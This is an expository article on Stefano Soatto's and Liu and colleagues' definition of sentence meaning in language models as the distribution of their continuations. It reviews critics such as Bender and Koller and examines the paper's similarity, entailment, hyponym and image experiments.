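# Stefano Soatto on meaning in large language models

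## The case that predicting text does not yield meaning

Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles and Amazon Web Services, argues that language models trained only to predict text can represent what sentences mean. The main statement of his view is *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, a 2024 paper he wrote with Liu, Trager and three others. It defines a sentence's meaning for a model as the distribution of texts that could follow it.

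These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They are autoregressive, which means they write by predicting one token at a time from all the tokens before it. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token of existing text. For example, after "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a", a good model gives a fair probability to "knife" or "sword" and almost none to "although". Training compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make that token more probable. The trained model can also continue after the sentence ends, perhaps with a sentence about pouring coloured water into the bottle. A continuation of a text is any sequence of tokens that the model may produce after it.

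An equivalence class is a set of items that count as the same under a stated rule. If the rule is "says the same thing", then "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword" and "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle" belong to one class, and "A dog is barking at a fly" belongs to another. If the rule is "begins with the word A", the first and third sentences belong to one class and the second belongs to another. So whether equivalence classes capture meaning depends on the rule, and much of the dispute over language models is about whether text alone can supply a suitable one.

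### Form, intent and the octopus

The standard argument that predicting text cannot yield meaning comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they begin by separating form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke, such as getting somebody to open a window. Understanding means recovering i from e.

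They also allow for the conventional meaning of an expression, which stays constant across all its uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the distinction between what an expression means and what a speaker means by it to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. Allowing for conventional meaning doesn't change the argument, because it too needs an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, and that also lies outside the text.

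A model in pre-training sees expressions but not the intents paired with them, and neither more text nor a better architecture supplies those intents. Bender and Koller illustrate this with a model that reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. They call the test ridiculous and say that is the point, because what makes it unfair is what the training data lacks. The data lacks grounding, the link between an expression and the things, experiences or intentions it is about.

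Their best-known illustration puts two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands joined by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well because it mostly needs to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it remembers that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A may well be satisfied. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot connect the words to sticks and bears, so the deception fails.

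The catapult scene supports the argument better than the bear scene does. O's reply passes, but A alone made sense of it, so a successful conversation does not prove that both parties mean something. The bear scene adds a prediction about behaviour, which has held up poorly. Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice. This does not refute their 2020 claim outright, because it covers only systems trained purely on string prediction, and chatbots also learn from human ratings and often from images. But Bender and Koller expected O to fail because people keep saying new things, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That reason looks weak now that models can handle so many messages nobody has sent before.

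Bender and Koller grant that the internal representations of neural networks capture semantic similarity, which they call "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Similarity is a large part of what the 2024 paper tests. They also reject an appeal to Wittgenstein's "meaning is use", which Liu and colleagues later cite as a source of their approach. For Bender and Koller, "use" means people getting their intents across in the real world, not the distribution of words in a corpus.

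Translation is a harder case for Bender and Koller. Some systems had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences and only a text-prediction objective. Bender and Koller write that if such systems matched ones trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and might mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. They could give the same answer about almost any other success. To that extent, their thesis is about what the word "meaning" should cover, and performance alone will not settle it.

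### Stochastic parrots

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, adopted the premise that training data is only form and added an account of why readers are so easily convinced. They argue that people understand one another by guessing at beliefs, intentions and shared knowledge. Readers do this even with writers they have never met, forming a partial model of who the writer is, and they cannot help doing the same with machine-made text. The coherence they find there is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". The paper describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

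The phrase also implies that nobody takes responsibility for what the model produces. The harms the paper lists include Israeli police arresting a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The man did mean something by his words, but readers mistook the fluent translation for what he meant.

Test results from the period gave the critics some support. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a benchmark in which a model must choose which of two statements fits an argument. Google's model BERT scored close to humans on it. Researchers then found that single words such as "not" were enough to predict many of the answers, and when they removed those cues, BERT fell to roughly random guessing. A high score can therefore come from a shortcut, though this result does not show that every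 high score does, and BERT is a small model by later standards.

Bender has not softened her view. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, published in January, Bender and Inie (2026) call these products "probabilistic automation systems" with limitations that make them "fundamentally different from human cognition". They even object to saying that a chatbot makes mistakes or answers questions.

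Researchers in the field have been less sure. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found no definitive reason to think that foundation models could never understand language, but they did not find it obvious that the models could. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense.

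### A proof about ungrounded text

One objection to Bender and Koller is that text contains some grounding. For example, Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller answered that a learner must already know how to recognize and interpret a unit test, and so already has partial grounding. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalized this exchange mathematically.

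The argument starts from assertions, lines of code stating that two expressions have the same value at that point in a program. The learner can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have equal values in any surrounding context, rather than relying on the assertions that happen to appear in a corpus. After finitely many questions, the learner must write down a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, then uses these representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in a given context. If it always decides correctly, the learner has emulated the language's semantics.

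Their first theorem shows that emulation is possible if every expression keeps one value wherever it can occur, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. The method is to go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask whether each equals the target expression, and record the position of the first match. Expressions with equal values get the same number. The search always ends, because at worst the target matches itself.

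The second theorem concerns languages in which values vary with context. One example is a family of languages made up of small Python programs, in which a function, leq(), checks whether a number n is less than a hidden number m. The value of n varies between programs, while m is fixed for each language and may be any natural number or infinity. The learner has to represent leq() and the constant True. If m is infinite, the two are equal in every program, and the oracle returns that answer each time. The learner must stop after trying values of n up to some largest value q. But it would have received the same answers if m were q + 1, and in that language leq() is false for every n above q. The learner therefore produces identical representations for two different languages and is wrong about at least one of them.

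This impossibility result is real but narrow, because it applies only when a model must be perfect over an unlimited range of n. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known maximum, a binary search finds m with a number of questions that grows only as the logarithm of that maximum. They also write that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there. The theorem does not rule out a model that is nearly always right about ordinary English. Unlike Bender and Koller, Merrill and colleagues judge understanding by whether representations preserve relations between expressions, such as having the same value. Soatto's definitions of meaning are also relational.

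### Soatto's position in May 2023

Soatto started out closer to the critics than his later work suggests. In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), he, Paulo Tabuada, Pratik Chaudhari and Tian Yu Liu deny meaning to models fresh from pre-training. They define a meaning as an equivalence class of complete sentences. The classes come from a function they call a discriminant, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers that a classifier can sort. Two sentences have the same meaning if they land in the same class, even if they share no tokens.

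They argue that the discriminant has to come from outside the data. For images, it comes from the physical world. A robot that takes some pixels for a chair can test the guess by trying to sit down. For text, the source is a human brain, which nobody can inspect to check what a sentence meant, so people can only explain sentences with other sentences. "Language cannot be grounded with language", they write. That leaves human annotation, in which people score or rank sentences and the model extends their judgements to sentences it has not seen. If the annotators contradict one another, meaning becomes uncertain to the same degree.

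Soatto and his co-authors do not cite Bender and Koller, and they agree with them only in part. Both groups hold that text needs something added to it, but Bender and Koller require a link to intents and things in the world, while Soatto and his co-authors consider labels enough. With labels, the octopus could learn which messages people liked, but it still would not learn what a coconut is.

They argue that there is "no meaning to be found in a pre-trained LLM" (large language model). Their reason is more technical than those in the 2020 argument. They define a sentence as a sequence of tokens that ends with a special end-of-sentence token, and they assign meanings only to complete sentences. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token of an incomplete sentence. Once the end token arrives, there is nothing left to predict, so the model never has to represent the sentence as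 a whole. In a footnote, they call pre-training "idiotic", in the old sense of being concerned only with itself.

This depends heavily on the end token. In ordinary text, another sentence usually follows, and a model in pre-training has to predict that one too. The 2023 paper notes that a pre-trained model can group texts for which it predicts similar next tokens, but does not count this grouping as meaning. The 2024 definition applies that idea to whole continuations.

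Soatto and colleagues backed the claim with a small experiment. They gave models two answers and asked which one people had preferred, using six datasets of human choices. Each prompt included two worked examples, and they repeated the test with 20 random selections of examples. "Chance" is the score from always giving the same reply. The ceiling is the score of the best public reward model, a model that developers train on human choices for this task. LLaMA-7B had only been pre-trained, while Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B with further training to follow instructions. The figures are percentages of correct picks.

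| Dataset | Chance | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50.3 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 |
| Harmless | 51.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| WebGPT | 57.3 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| askphysics | 53.5 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 78.1 |
| askengineers | 53.0 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| explainlikeimfive | 53.8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 |

The paper describes LLaMA-7B as marginally better than chance. That is fair for most of the rows, but it overstates the model's performance on Harmless and understates it on Helpful, where the model scores about halfway between chance and the reward model. Further training does not help everywhere, since Alpaca-7B, which was trained from LLaMA-7B, does slightly worse on Helpful. The scores also varied widely with the choice of examples in the prompt, so a low score may mean only that the model did not infer the task from them.

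The larger problem is that the experiment measures preference. People will prefer the politer of two answers that mean the same thing, and they can be equally pleased by two answers that contradict each other. The 2023 definition permits the test because it lets any rule for sorting sentences produce "meanings", including a rule based on which sentence people liked better. Having the same meaning in the ordinary sense, as the two sentences about the sword and the bottle do, is a different property, and a model could represent it well while scoring at chance on all six datasets.

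## Meaning defined as the distribution of continuations

Liu and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023, five months after *Taming AI Bots*. They sort sentences using the model's own predictions, where the earlier paper relied on annotators. Two texts mean the same thing to a model if it predicts the same distribution of continuations for both. This definition also gives incomplete sentences a meaning and applies to models that have only been pre-trained, both of which *Taming AI Bots* had excluded.

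Liu and colleagues wanted to find out how a model treats two sentences without prompting it or training it further. If a model is asked whether two sentences are similar, its answer depends on how the question is worded, and it may call them similar without treating them alike when it predicts text. Training the model further to produce useful summaries of sentences changes its weights, so the result describes a different model.

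### The score

Take a text s and a possible continuation t, made up of m tokens, a₁ to aₘ. The score of t after s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model M gives these tokens:

M(t | s) = [P(a₁ | s) × P(a₂ | s a₁) × … × P(aₘ | s a₁ … aₘ₋₁)]^(1/m)

For example, if a continuation has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the score is the cube root of that, about 0.22. Without the root, long continuations would nearly always score lower than short ones. The logarithm of the score is the average of the tokens' log probabilities.

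The meaning representation of s is the function M_s, which gives every possible continuation its score after s. If two texts have the same function, the model's predictions do not distinguish them. "Distribution" is a slightly loose name for this function, because the scores do not add up to one. Liu and colleagues deliberately do not normalize them, because they later compare scores directly to see whether one meaning contains another.

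Some earlier methods represented a sentence only by the probabilities of the next token. This is the special case m = 1, and it loses most of the content, because "The" is often the most likely next token whatever the text was about. It could follow "A man is playing a flute." just as well as "A dog is barking at a fly." The difference shows up a few words later, when the text mentions the dog's owner.

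The definition also includes things that few people would call meaning, because M_s reflects everything in a text that affects what comes next, including its style. Liu and colleagues give the example of "The dog ate the bone" with and without a full stop. Only the version with the full stop is likely to be followed by a capital letter, so the two have different representations. They fix this by adding a full stop to any sentence that lacks final punctuation. Other cases are harder to fix. An English sentence and its French translation would probably have representations that are far apart, because each would mostly lead to more text in its own language.

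### Where the idea comes from

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed what is now called the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, quotes his claim that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Sahlgren points out that this concerns only differences. Distributions can show how much two words differ in meaning, but not what either refers to, because reference involves something outside language. The same is true of M_s, so the 2024 definition does not provide the grounding that Bender and Koller ask for.

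The slogan "meaning is use" is broader than what Wittgenstein wrote. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analysing questionnaires, notes that he made the claim only for a large class of cases.

Sahlgren separates two ways in which words can be related. "Wolf" and "hungry" occur together in "the wolf is hungry", while "hungry" and "thirsty" can replace each other in that sentence. The 2024 method of Liu and colleagues is about replacement, and checks whether two sentences, u and v, lead to the same continuations. Measuring how likely v is to come right after u would be simpler, but a sentence that naturally follows another usually adds something new.

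Older computational methods, such as word2vec, collected statistics from a body of text and turned them into a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. Liu and colleagues instead use the distribution of continuations itself as the representation. A body of text can hardly supply such a distribution for whole sentences, since most sentences occur in it once or never, but a language model can generate as many continuations of any sentence as needed.

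In *An enriched category theory of language*, Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021) had already defined the meaning of a text mathematically, as a function that gives every other text the probability that it extends the first. They also worked out counterparts of "and", "or" and "implies". In a simplified version of their theory, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text containing "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". Liu and colleagues call this work closely related to theirs but purely theoretical. They add a way to estimate such functions from real models and compare them with human judgements.

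The distribution is also closely related to the model's vectors. A language model computes its predictions from internal vectors, so these must contain the information needed for the predictions. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* makes this precise by showing that the vectors of autoregressive models correspond to "predictive sufficient statistics", summaries that keep whatever matters for predicting what comes next. The advantage of the distribution is that people can read it, since it consists of ordinary texts, each with a number attached.

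### The link to automata

Computer science has long had an exact version of this definition for languages with yes-or-no rules. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between states. Suppose a language consists of strings of a's and b's in which b never directly follows another b. The strings "ab" and "bab" can be continued in the same ways, by any legal string that does not start with b. After "a" or "aba", the next symbol can also be b. An automaton needs only three states to check a string in this language, one for legal strings that end in b, one for all other legal strings, and one for strings that have already broken the rule.

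Two beginnings that allow exactly the same continuations are called Nerode-equivalent. The smallest automaton for a language has one state for each class of equivalent beginnings. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that once two beginnings lead to the same state, any other differences between them do not affect which continuations the language allows.

If a model's scores were all 0 or 1, M_s would be the set of allowed continuations. The meanings of all the texts the model accepts would then be the states of the smallest automaton for its language. So a rule for sorting texts into classes can come from text alone, contrary to the claim in the 2023 paper that it must come from outside. Whether these classes match what people mean by "meaning" is a separate question.

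Real models match automata less closely, because their scores can take any value between 0 and 1. Two different sentences will hardly ever have the same scores for every continuation, so requiring strict equality would put almost every sentence in its own class. The theory is also of little use for very unlikely texts. A rule about which strings a model can produce does not determine what it would write after a string it would never produce, and Liu and colleagues warn that such continuations may be completely unpredictable.

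### Measuring the distance between two sentences

Because exact matches are so rare, it is more useful to measure how far apart two meanings are. To compare sentences u and v, Liu and colleagues have the model write 20 continuations of each, for a pool of 40. The model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities and stops after 20 tokens, or earlier if it produces its end marker.

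The model then scores all 40 continuations after u and again after v. The distance between the sentences is the average, over all 40 continuations t, of the absolute difference between log M_u(t) and log M_v(t). Using the same continuations for both sentences avoids comparing the probabilities of two different texts, which Liu and colleagues consider unreliable even when the texts are equally long. The method is slower than a vector method because it needs new sampling and scoring for every new pair of sentences, while a vector method processes each sentence once.

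A small example shows the arithmetic. Sentence u is "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" and sentence v is "A dog is barking", both from Liu and colleagues. The continuations and scores are invented, and there are three continuations instead of 40.

| Invented continuation | Score after u | Score after v | Difference of logs | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The noise is keeping everyone awake." | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.069 | 0.28 |
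| "He always does this when his owners go out." | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.386 | 0.05 |
| "Another dog answers from across the road." | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.182 | 0.10 |

The distance between u and v is the average of the three differences, 0.546, so the two scores for a continuation typically differ by a factor of about 1.7. Most of the distance comes from the sentence about the owners, which fits well after a remark about the neighbour's dog but is abrupt after "A dog is barking".

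### Containment and entailment

Distance is the same in both directions, but many relations between sentences, such as entailment, are not. One sentence entails another if its truth guarantees the other's. Sentence u entails v, because if Cody is barking then a dog is barking. But v does not entail u, since the barking dog could be a different one.

With yes-or-no scores, one set of continuations can contain another. Liu and colleagues extend this to graded scores: M_v lies below M_u if every continuation scores lower after v than after u. They note that this can never hold exactly with their score. In the simplest case, the scores of single-token continuations are probabilities that add up to one after either sentence, so they cannot all be lower after v.

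They can still measure how close the relation comes to holding. To do so, they define the meet of two meanings, a function that gives each continuation the lower of its two scores. If M_v lay below M_u, the score after v would always be the lower one, and the meet would equal M_v. The entailment test therefore checks which sentence is closer to the meet. If v is closer, the answer is that u entails v, and otherwise that v entails u. In the example, the meet has the scores 0.28, 0.05 and 0.10. It lies 0.061 from v and 0.485 from u, so the test correctly gives the answer that u entails v.

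Liu and colleagues assume that the vaguer sentence has the smaller meaning, which may seem odd. They justify this by comparing what each sentence implies. Whatever follows from "A dog is barking" (v) also follows from "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" (u), so u has all the consequences of v and more. If continuations were simply consequences, the continuations of v would be contained in those of u, as they assume. They admit that many continuations are not consequences. For example, "The dog's name is Spot" fits after v but not after u. But they argue that consequences are common enough among continuations to decide the direction of containment.

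Logic alone does not support that choice. A more specific sentence has more consequences, but it also rules out more. Any sentence compatible with u is also compatible with v, while "The dog's name is Spot" is compatible only with v. If continuations were all the sentences compatible with what came before, containment would be reversed. Which effect is larger depends on how people write.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which others, if the writers of its training text followed Grice's principles of communication. Such writers avoid redundancy, so they would seldom add a sentence that their previous one had already implied. That would count against the premise about consequences. But Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics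 Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real models and found that it detected entailment well above chance only when its direction was reversed. They concluded that the theory had not properly accounted for redundancy in human writing. This makes the premise more plausible but does not confirm it, because their test is a different one.

### What the entailment test computes

Strictly, measuring the distance to the meet would require continuations sampled from the meet. Liu and colleagues instead reuse the continuations sampled from u and v, which takes less computation and which they found to work about as well. This shortcut makes the test much simpler, as the following derivation shows. The derivation is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions.

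For each continuation, consider how far log M_u is above the log of the lower score. If u has the lower score, this gap is zero. Otherwise it is log M_u − log M_v. The gap for v works the same way with the letters swapped. Subtracting the gap for v from the gap for u gives log M_u − log M_v in both cases. Averaged over the pool, this becomes:

(distance from u to the meet) − (distance from v to the meet) = (average of log M_u) − (average of log M_v)

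The meet cancels out, so the test only compares the average log scores that the two sentences give the pooled continuations. The sentence with the higher average is taken to entail the other. In the example, the averages are −1.71 for u and −2.13 for v. Their difference, 0.42, is also the difference between 0.485 and 0.061.

A single large gap can therefore outweigh many small ones, because the test does not check containment one continuation at a time. Without the continuation about Cody's owners, the test would give the opposite answer in the example. The test also always picks a direction, even for two unrelated sentences, so its result shows the direction of an entailment only if somebody already knows one exists. Scoring all sentences on one fixed pool would rank them on a single scale, whereas true containment leaves many pairs unranked.

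Half of the continuations in the pool come from u and half from v. For each sentence's continuations, the average gap measures how much worse the model predicts them after the other sentence. With equally long continuations and a large enough pool, these two averages are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. Under the test, u entails v when the average gap is larger for u's continuations. That suits the example, because remarks about Cody's owners are surprising after "A dog is barking", while much of what follows "A dog is barking" would still make sense after a sentence about Cody. The test keeps something of the original intuition of containment, but it measures an imbalance in how predictable the continuations are.

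### Words and their contexts

A word can occur anywhere in a sentence, so what comes after it is not enough to define its meaning. In the language without double b's, "b" and "ab" allow the same continuations at the start of a string, but after an earlier b only "ab" is legal. Liu and colleagues therefore represent a word by the contexts on both sides of it. The representation of a word w assigns each pair of left context s and right context t the score of the whole passage s w t.

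Autoregressive models generate text only forwards, so they cannot easily produce the text that comes before a given word. To compare two words, Liu and colleagues instead take up to 100 paragraphs containing each word from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text. They replace the word with the other one, score both versions of every paragraph, and compute the meet as before. In the hyponym test, they then take the word closer to the meet to be the hyponym, or narrower term, as "puppy" is to "dog".

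Here the more specific item has the smaller meaning, the reverse of what happens with sentences. This is because a general word can usually replace a specific one. If "The dog is barking" is true, so is "The animal is barking". This works when a noun refers to a particular thing. In statements about a whole class, the specific word can replace the general one instead, so "Any dog is an animal" implies "Any German Shepherd is an animal". Liu and colleagues expect references to particular things to be more common, especially with singular nouns.

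Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, had tested the same idea on word statistics. They expected the typical contexts of a specific word to occur with the general word too. This held for 97 of the 113 word pairs that human judges considered entailments, and most of the exceptions involved words with several senses, such as "capital" in the sense of money. The reverse inference was weaker, as 97 of the 139 pairs that passed the inclusion test were entailments.

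The argument from replacement concerns truth, but the model scores text by how likely people are to write it. "The animal is barking" may be true, but most people would write "dog". The simplification of the entailment test applies here too, so the hyponym is the word whose versions of the paragraphs have the lower average log score. The text before the word is the same in both versions and cancels out, leaving the probability of the word and of the text after it. This gives common words an advantage. General words are often more common than specific ones, so the test may partly measure frequency. Geffet and Dagan describe an earlier inclusion test with this problem. It found the more general word with 71% precision, but choosing the more frequent word gave 70%. Liu and colleagues compare their hyponym test only with random guessing, which does not rule out frequency as an explanation for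 their results.

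## How well the definition matches human judgement

A precise definition of what sentences mean to a model could still have little to do with what they mean to people. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the model's distances with human ratings of similarity, and its predictions about containment with human labels. They used models from 2023 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones. The number in a name such as LLaMA-33B is the model's size in billions of weights.

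### Sentence similarity

The main experiment uses seven public datasets of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, multiplied by 100. It is 100 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the raters, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Four simpler methods used the same Falcon-7B model. Conditional likelihood scores one sentence as a continuation of the other, and joint likelihood scores both sentences in a row. The other two methods compare next-token predictions, either right after each sentence or averaged over all positions in it. The table also includes two encoders, which turn a whole sentence into vectors and do not generate a continuation. One of them, SimCSE-BERT, was trained specifically to compare sentences.

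| Method | Model | Average over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Continuations | GPT-2-XL | 56.5 |
| Continuations | Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
| Continuations | LLaMA-13B | 65.3 |
| Continuations | LLaMA-33B | 66.6 |
| Conditional likelihood | Falcon-7B | 47.5 |
| Joint likelihood | Falcon-7B | 33.5 |
| Next-token predictions, averaged | Falcon-7B | 24.5 |
| Next-token prediction after the sentence | Falcon-7B | 22.4 |
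| Averaged vectors | ST5 encoder, 11B | 58.0 |
| Vectors trained for similarity | SimCSE-BERT | 76.3 |

On Falcon-7B, comparing continuations beats the best simple method by 18 points. The two next-token methods do worst, as Liu and colleagues expected. Comparing continuations beats encoders less consistently. GPT-2-XL scores below ST5, and on one dataset, STS14, averaged BERT vectors score 58.0, compared with 54.6 for LLaMA-33B.

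Liu and colleagues expect larger models to score higher still. Scores rise steeply up to Falcon-7B, but the last three models are within 1.3 points of one another, even though the largest has almost five times as many weights as the smallest. The models also come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Training on human feedback made almost no difference to how well the models matched human judgement. LLaMA-13B scores 65.3 after pre-training alone. Vicuna-13B, which was further trained to follow instructions, scores 65.1, and StableVicuna-13B, which also learned from human ratings, scores 65.9. Soatto and his co-authors had argued in *Taming AI Bots* that a pre-trained model contains no meaning until annotators supply it, but by the 2024 measure, the pre-trained model already agrees with people about as much as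 the versions trained further.

Liu and colleagues used human ratings from the validation part of one dataset, STS-B, to choose the distance formula and the number and length of the continuations. This probably matters little. With LLaMA-13B, three other formulas score between 69.2 and 69.7 on STS-B, compared with 70.6 for the chosen one, although a fourth scores only 51.2.

Punctuation matters more. Without the added full stops, Falcon-7B's score falls from 65.7 to 60.1 and LLaMA-13B's from 65.3 to 58.9, although a human rater would hardly notice they were missing.

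### Results with prompts

Liu and colleagues claim that their method outperforms others that use neither task-specific training nor a prompt. This is true on average for the larger models. Methods with prompts are stronger competition. One of them, PromptEOL, asks the model to sum up a sentence in a single word and compares the resulting vectors. It scores 73.2 with OPT-1.3B, a model a tenth the size of LLaMA-13B. It scores lower with larger OPT models, down to 68.8 at 66 billion weights. On LLaMA-13B it scores 65.6, almost the same as the 65.3 that Liu and colleagues get from continuations. They take this as a sign that prompts need careful tuning for each model.

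Liu and colleagues' own method also improves with a prompt. Putting "The meaning of this sentence is:" before each sentence raises LLaMA-13B's score from 65.3 to 70.5. Adding "This sentence implies" after each sentence raises it to 77.8, slightly above SimCSE-BERT. They tried the first prompts that came to mind and did not search for good ones.

The gain of 12.5 points suggests that ordinary continuations contain a lot that raters ignore when they judge similarity, and that asking for implications removes some of it. So the model has more information about similarity than the definition captures without a prompt. But with a prompt, the result depends on both the prompt and the sentence, and the two prompts' scores differ by 7 points. Liu and colleagues had set out to avoid this dependence on wording.

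### The direction of entailment

The entailment test uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo but not the photo. The workers wrote one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption. Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs labelled as entailments and tested whether the model could tell which sentence entailed the other.

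The definition gave the correct answer for 65.7% of pairs with Falcon-7B, 63.6% with LLaMA-13B, 60.2% with GPT-2-XL and 58.1% with GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Joint likelihood, which picks the order in which the two sentences are more probable together, gets 59.3% with Falcon-7B, 6.4 points lower. The paper reports a lead of 9.3% over the likelihood methods, but that is joint likelihood's lead over guessing.

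Under the conditional likelihood rule, u entails v if v is more probable after u than u is after v. The rule's accuracy is 41.5%, which is worse than guessing. It still carries information, because reversing it would raise accuracy to 58.5%. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also found that their entailment test worked only in reverse.

A more serious problem is sentence length. The original captions in SNLI average 14.1 tokens and the workers' sentences 8.3. Entailed sentences are especially short. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that 60% of them have seven tokens or fewer, possibly because workers often just deleted words from the caption. In *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023) tried the rule that the longer sentence entails the shorter one, and it was right 92.6% of the time on SNLI. That is 27 points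 better than using Falcon-7B's continuations. Liu and colleagues report no length baseline.

A mild preference for longer sentences could produce Falcon-7B's whole result. Its test clearly doesn't just count words, because always picking the longer sentence would score much higher, at 92.6%. But a test that ignored content and picked the longer sentence in 68% of pairs would be right about 0.68 × 92.6% + 0.32 × 7.4% of the time, or roughly 65%. Such a preference is plausible because the test picks the sentence that makes the pooled continuations more predictable, and a longer sentence gives the model more to predict from.

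Length is partly a useful signal, though, because a caption with more detail usually needs more words and is also more likely to entail a vaguer one. A model that responded only to detail would therefore still tend to choose longer sentences. Pairs of equal length would separate the two explanations, and *Learning Probabilistic Sentence Representations from Paraphrases* (2020) describes such a test. It uses 120 entailment pairs from SNLI, and the best models, which had learned from paraphrases, get about 75% of them right. Another option is the SICK dataset, where the length rule scores only 69.1%. On the evidence so far, 65.7% is weak support for the idea that containment between continuations tracks entailment. A model that Yoda and colleagues trained on labelled pairs scores much higher, with 97.9% on SNLI and 88.7% on SICK.

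### Word hierarchies

For words, Liu and colleagues took 14 chains from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. One runs from "puppy" through "dog", "canine", "carnivore", "predator" and "animal" to "organism". Any two words in the same chain form a pair, which gives 166 pairs, and the test must identify the narrower word in each.

Falcon-7B gets 68.1% of the pairs right, GPT-2 65.7%, GPT-2-XL 63.9% and LLaMA-13B 62.7%. The smallest model comes second and the largest comes last, but the best and worst scores differ by only nine pairs, which is too few to rank the models. The pairs are also not independent, because one error about "predator" can make a model get several pairs in that chain wrong.

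It is hard to guess how much of this result could be explained by word frequency. Always choosing the rarer word as the narrower one would work for "puppy" and "dog" but fail for "dog" and "canine". Liu and colleagues also point out that the model's answers almost never form a circle, such as A below B, B below C and C below A, but ranking words by frequency would never produce a circle either.

### Images

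The definition applies to any model that assigns probabilities to continuations, including one that accepts images. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA, which takes images and text as input and writes text. They drew 1,000 pairs of images and 1,000 pairs of an image and a caption from Crisscrossed Captions, a dataset of photos and captions with human ratings. They compared the results with those of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text.

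On pairs of images, LLaVA's continuations reach a correlation of 81.5 with human judgement, against 72.1 for the best version of CLIP. On images paired with captions, they reach only 57.1, against 64.6 for CLIP. This is because LLaVA usually begins to describe a photo, but may continue a caption about a donkey in front of a restaurant with a story about the donkey or something unrelated. Under the definition, a photo and an accurate caption therefore have different meanings for LLaVA, as would a sentence and its French translation.

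Liu and colleagues got around this by extending both kinds of input with text that asks for a description of the image. That raised the caption result to 67.6. They report beating CLIP by 13.3% on captions, but that figure matches the average of the two tasks. On captions alone, the lead is 3 points, or just under 5%. These results don't directly show whether text alone is enough, because LLaVA also learned from images.

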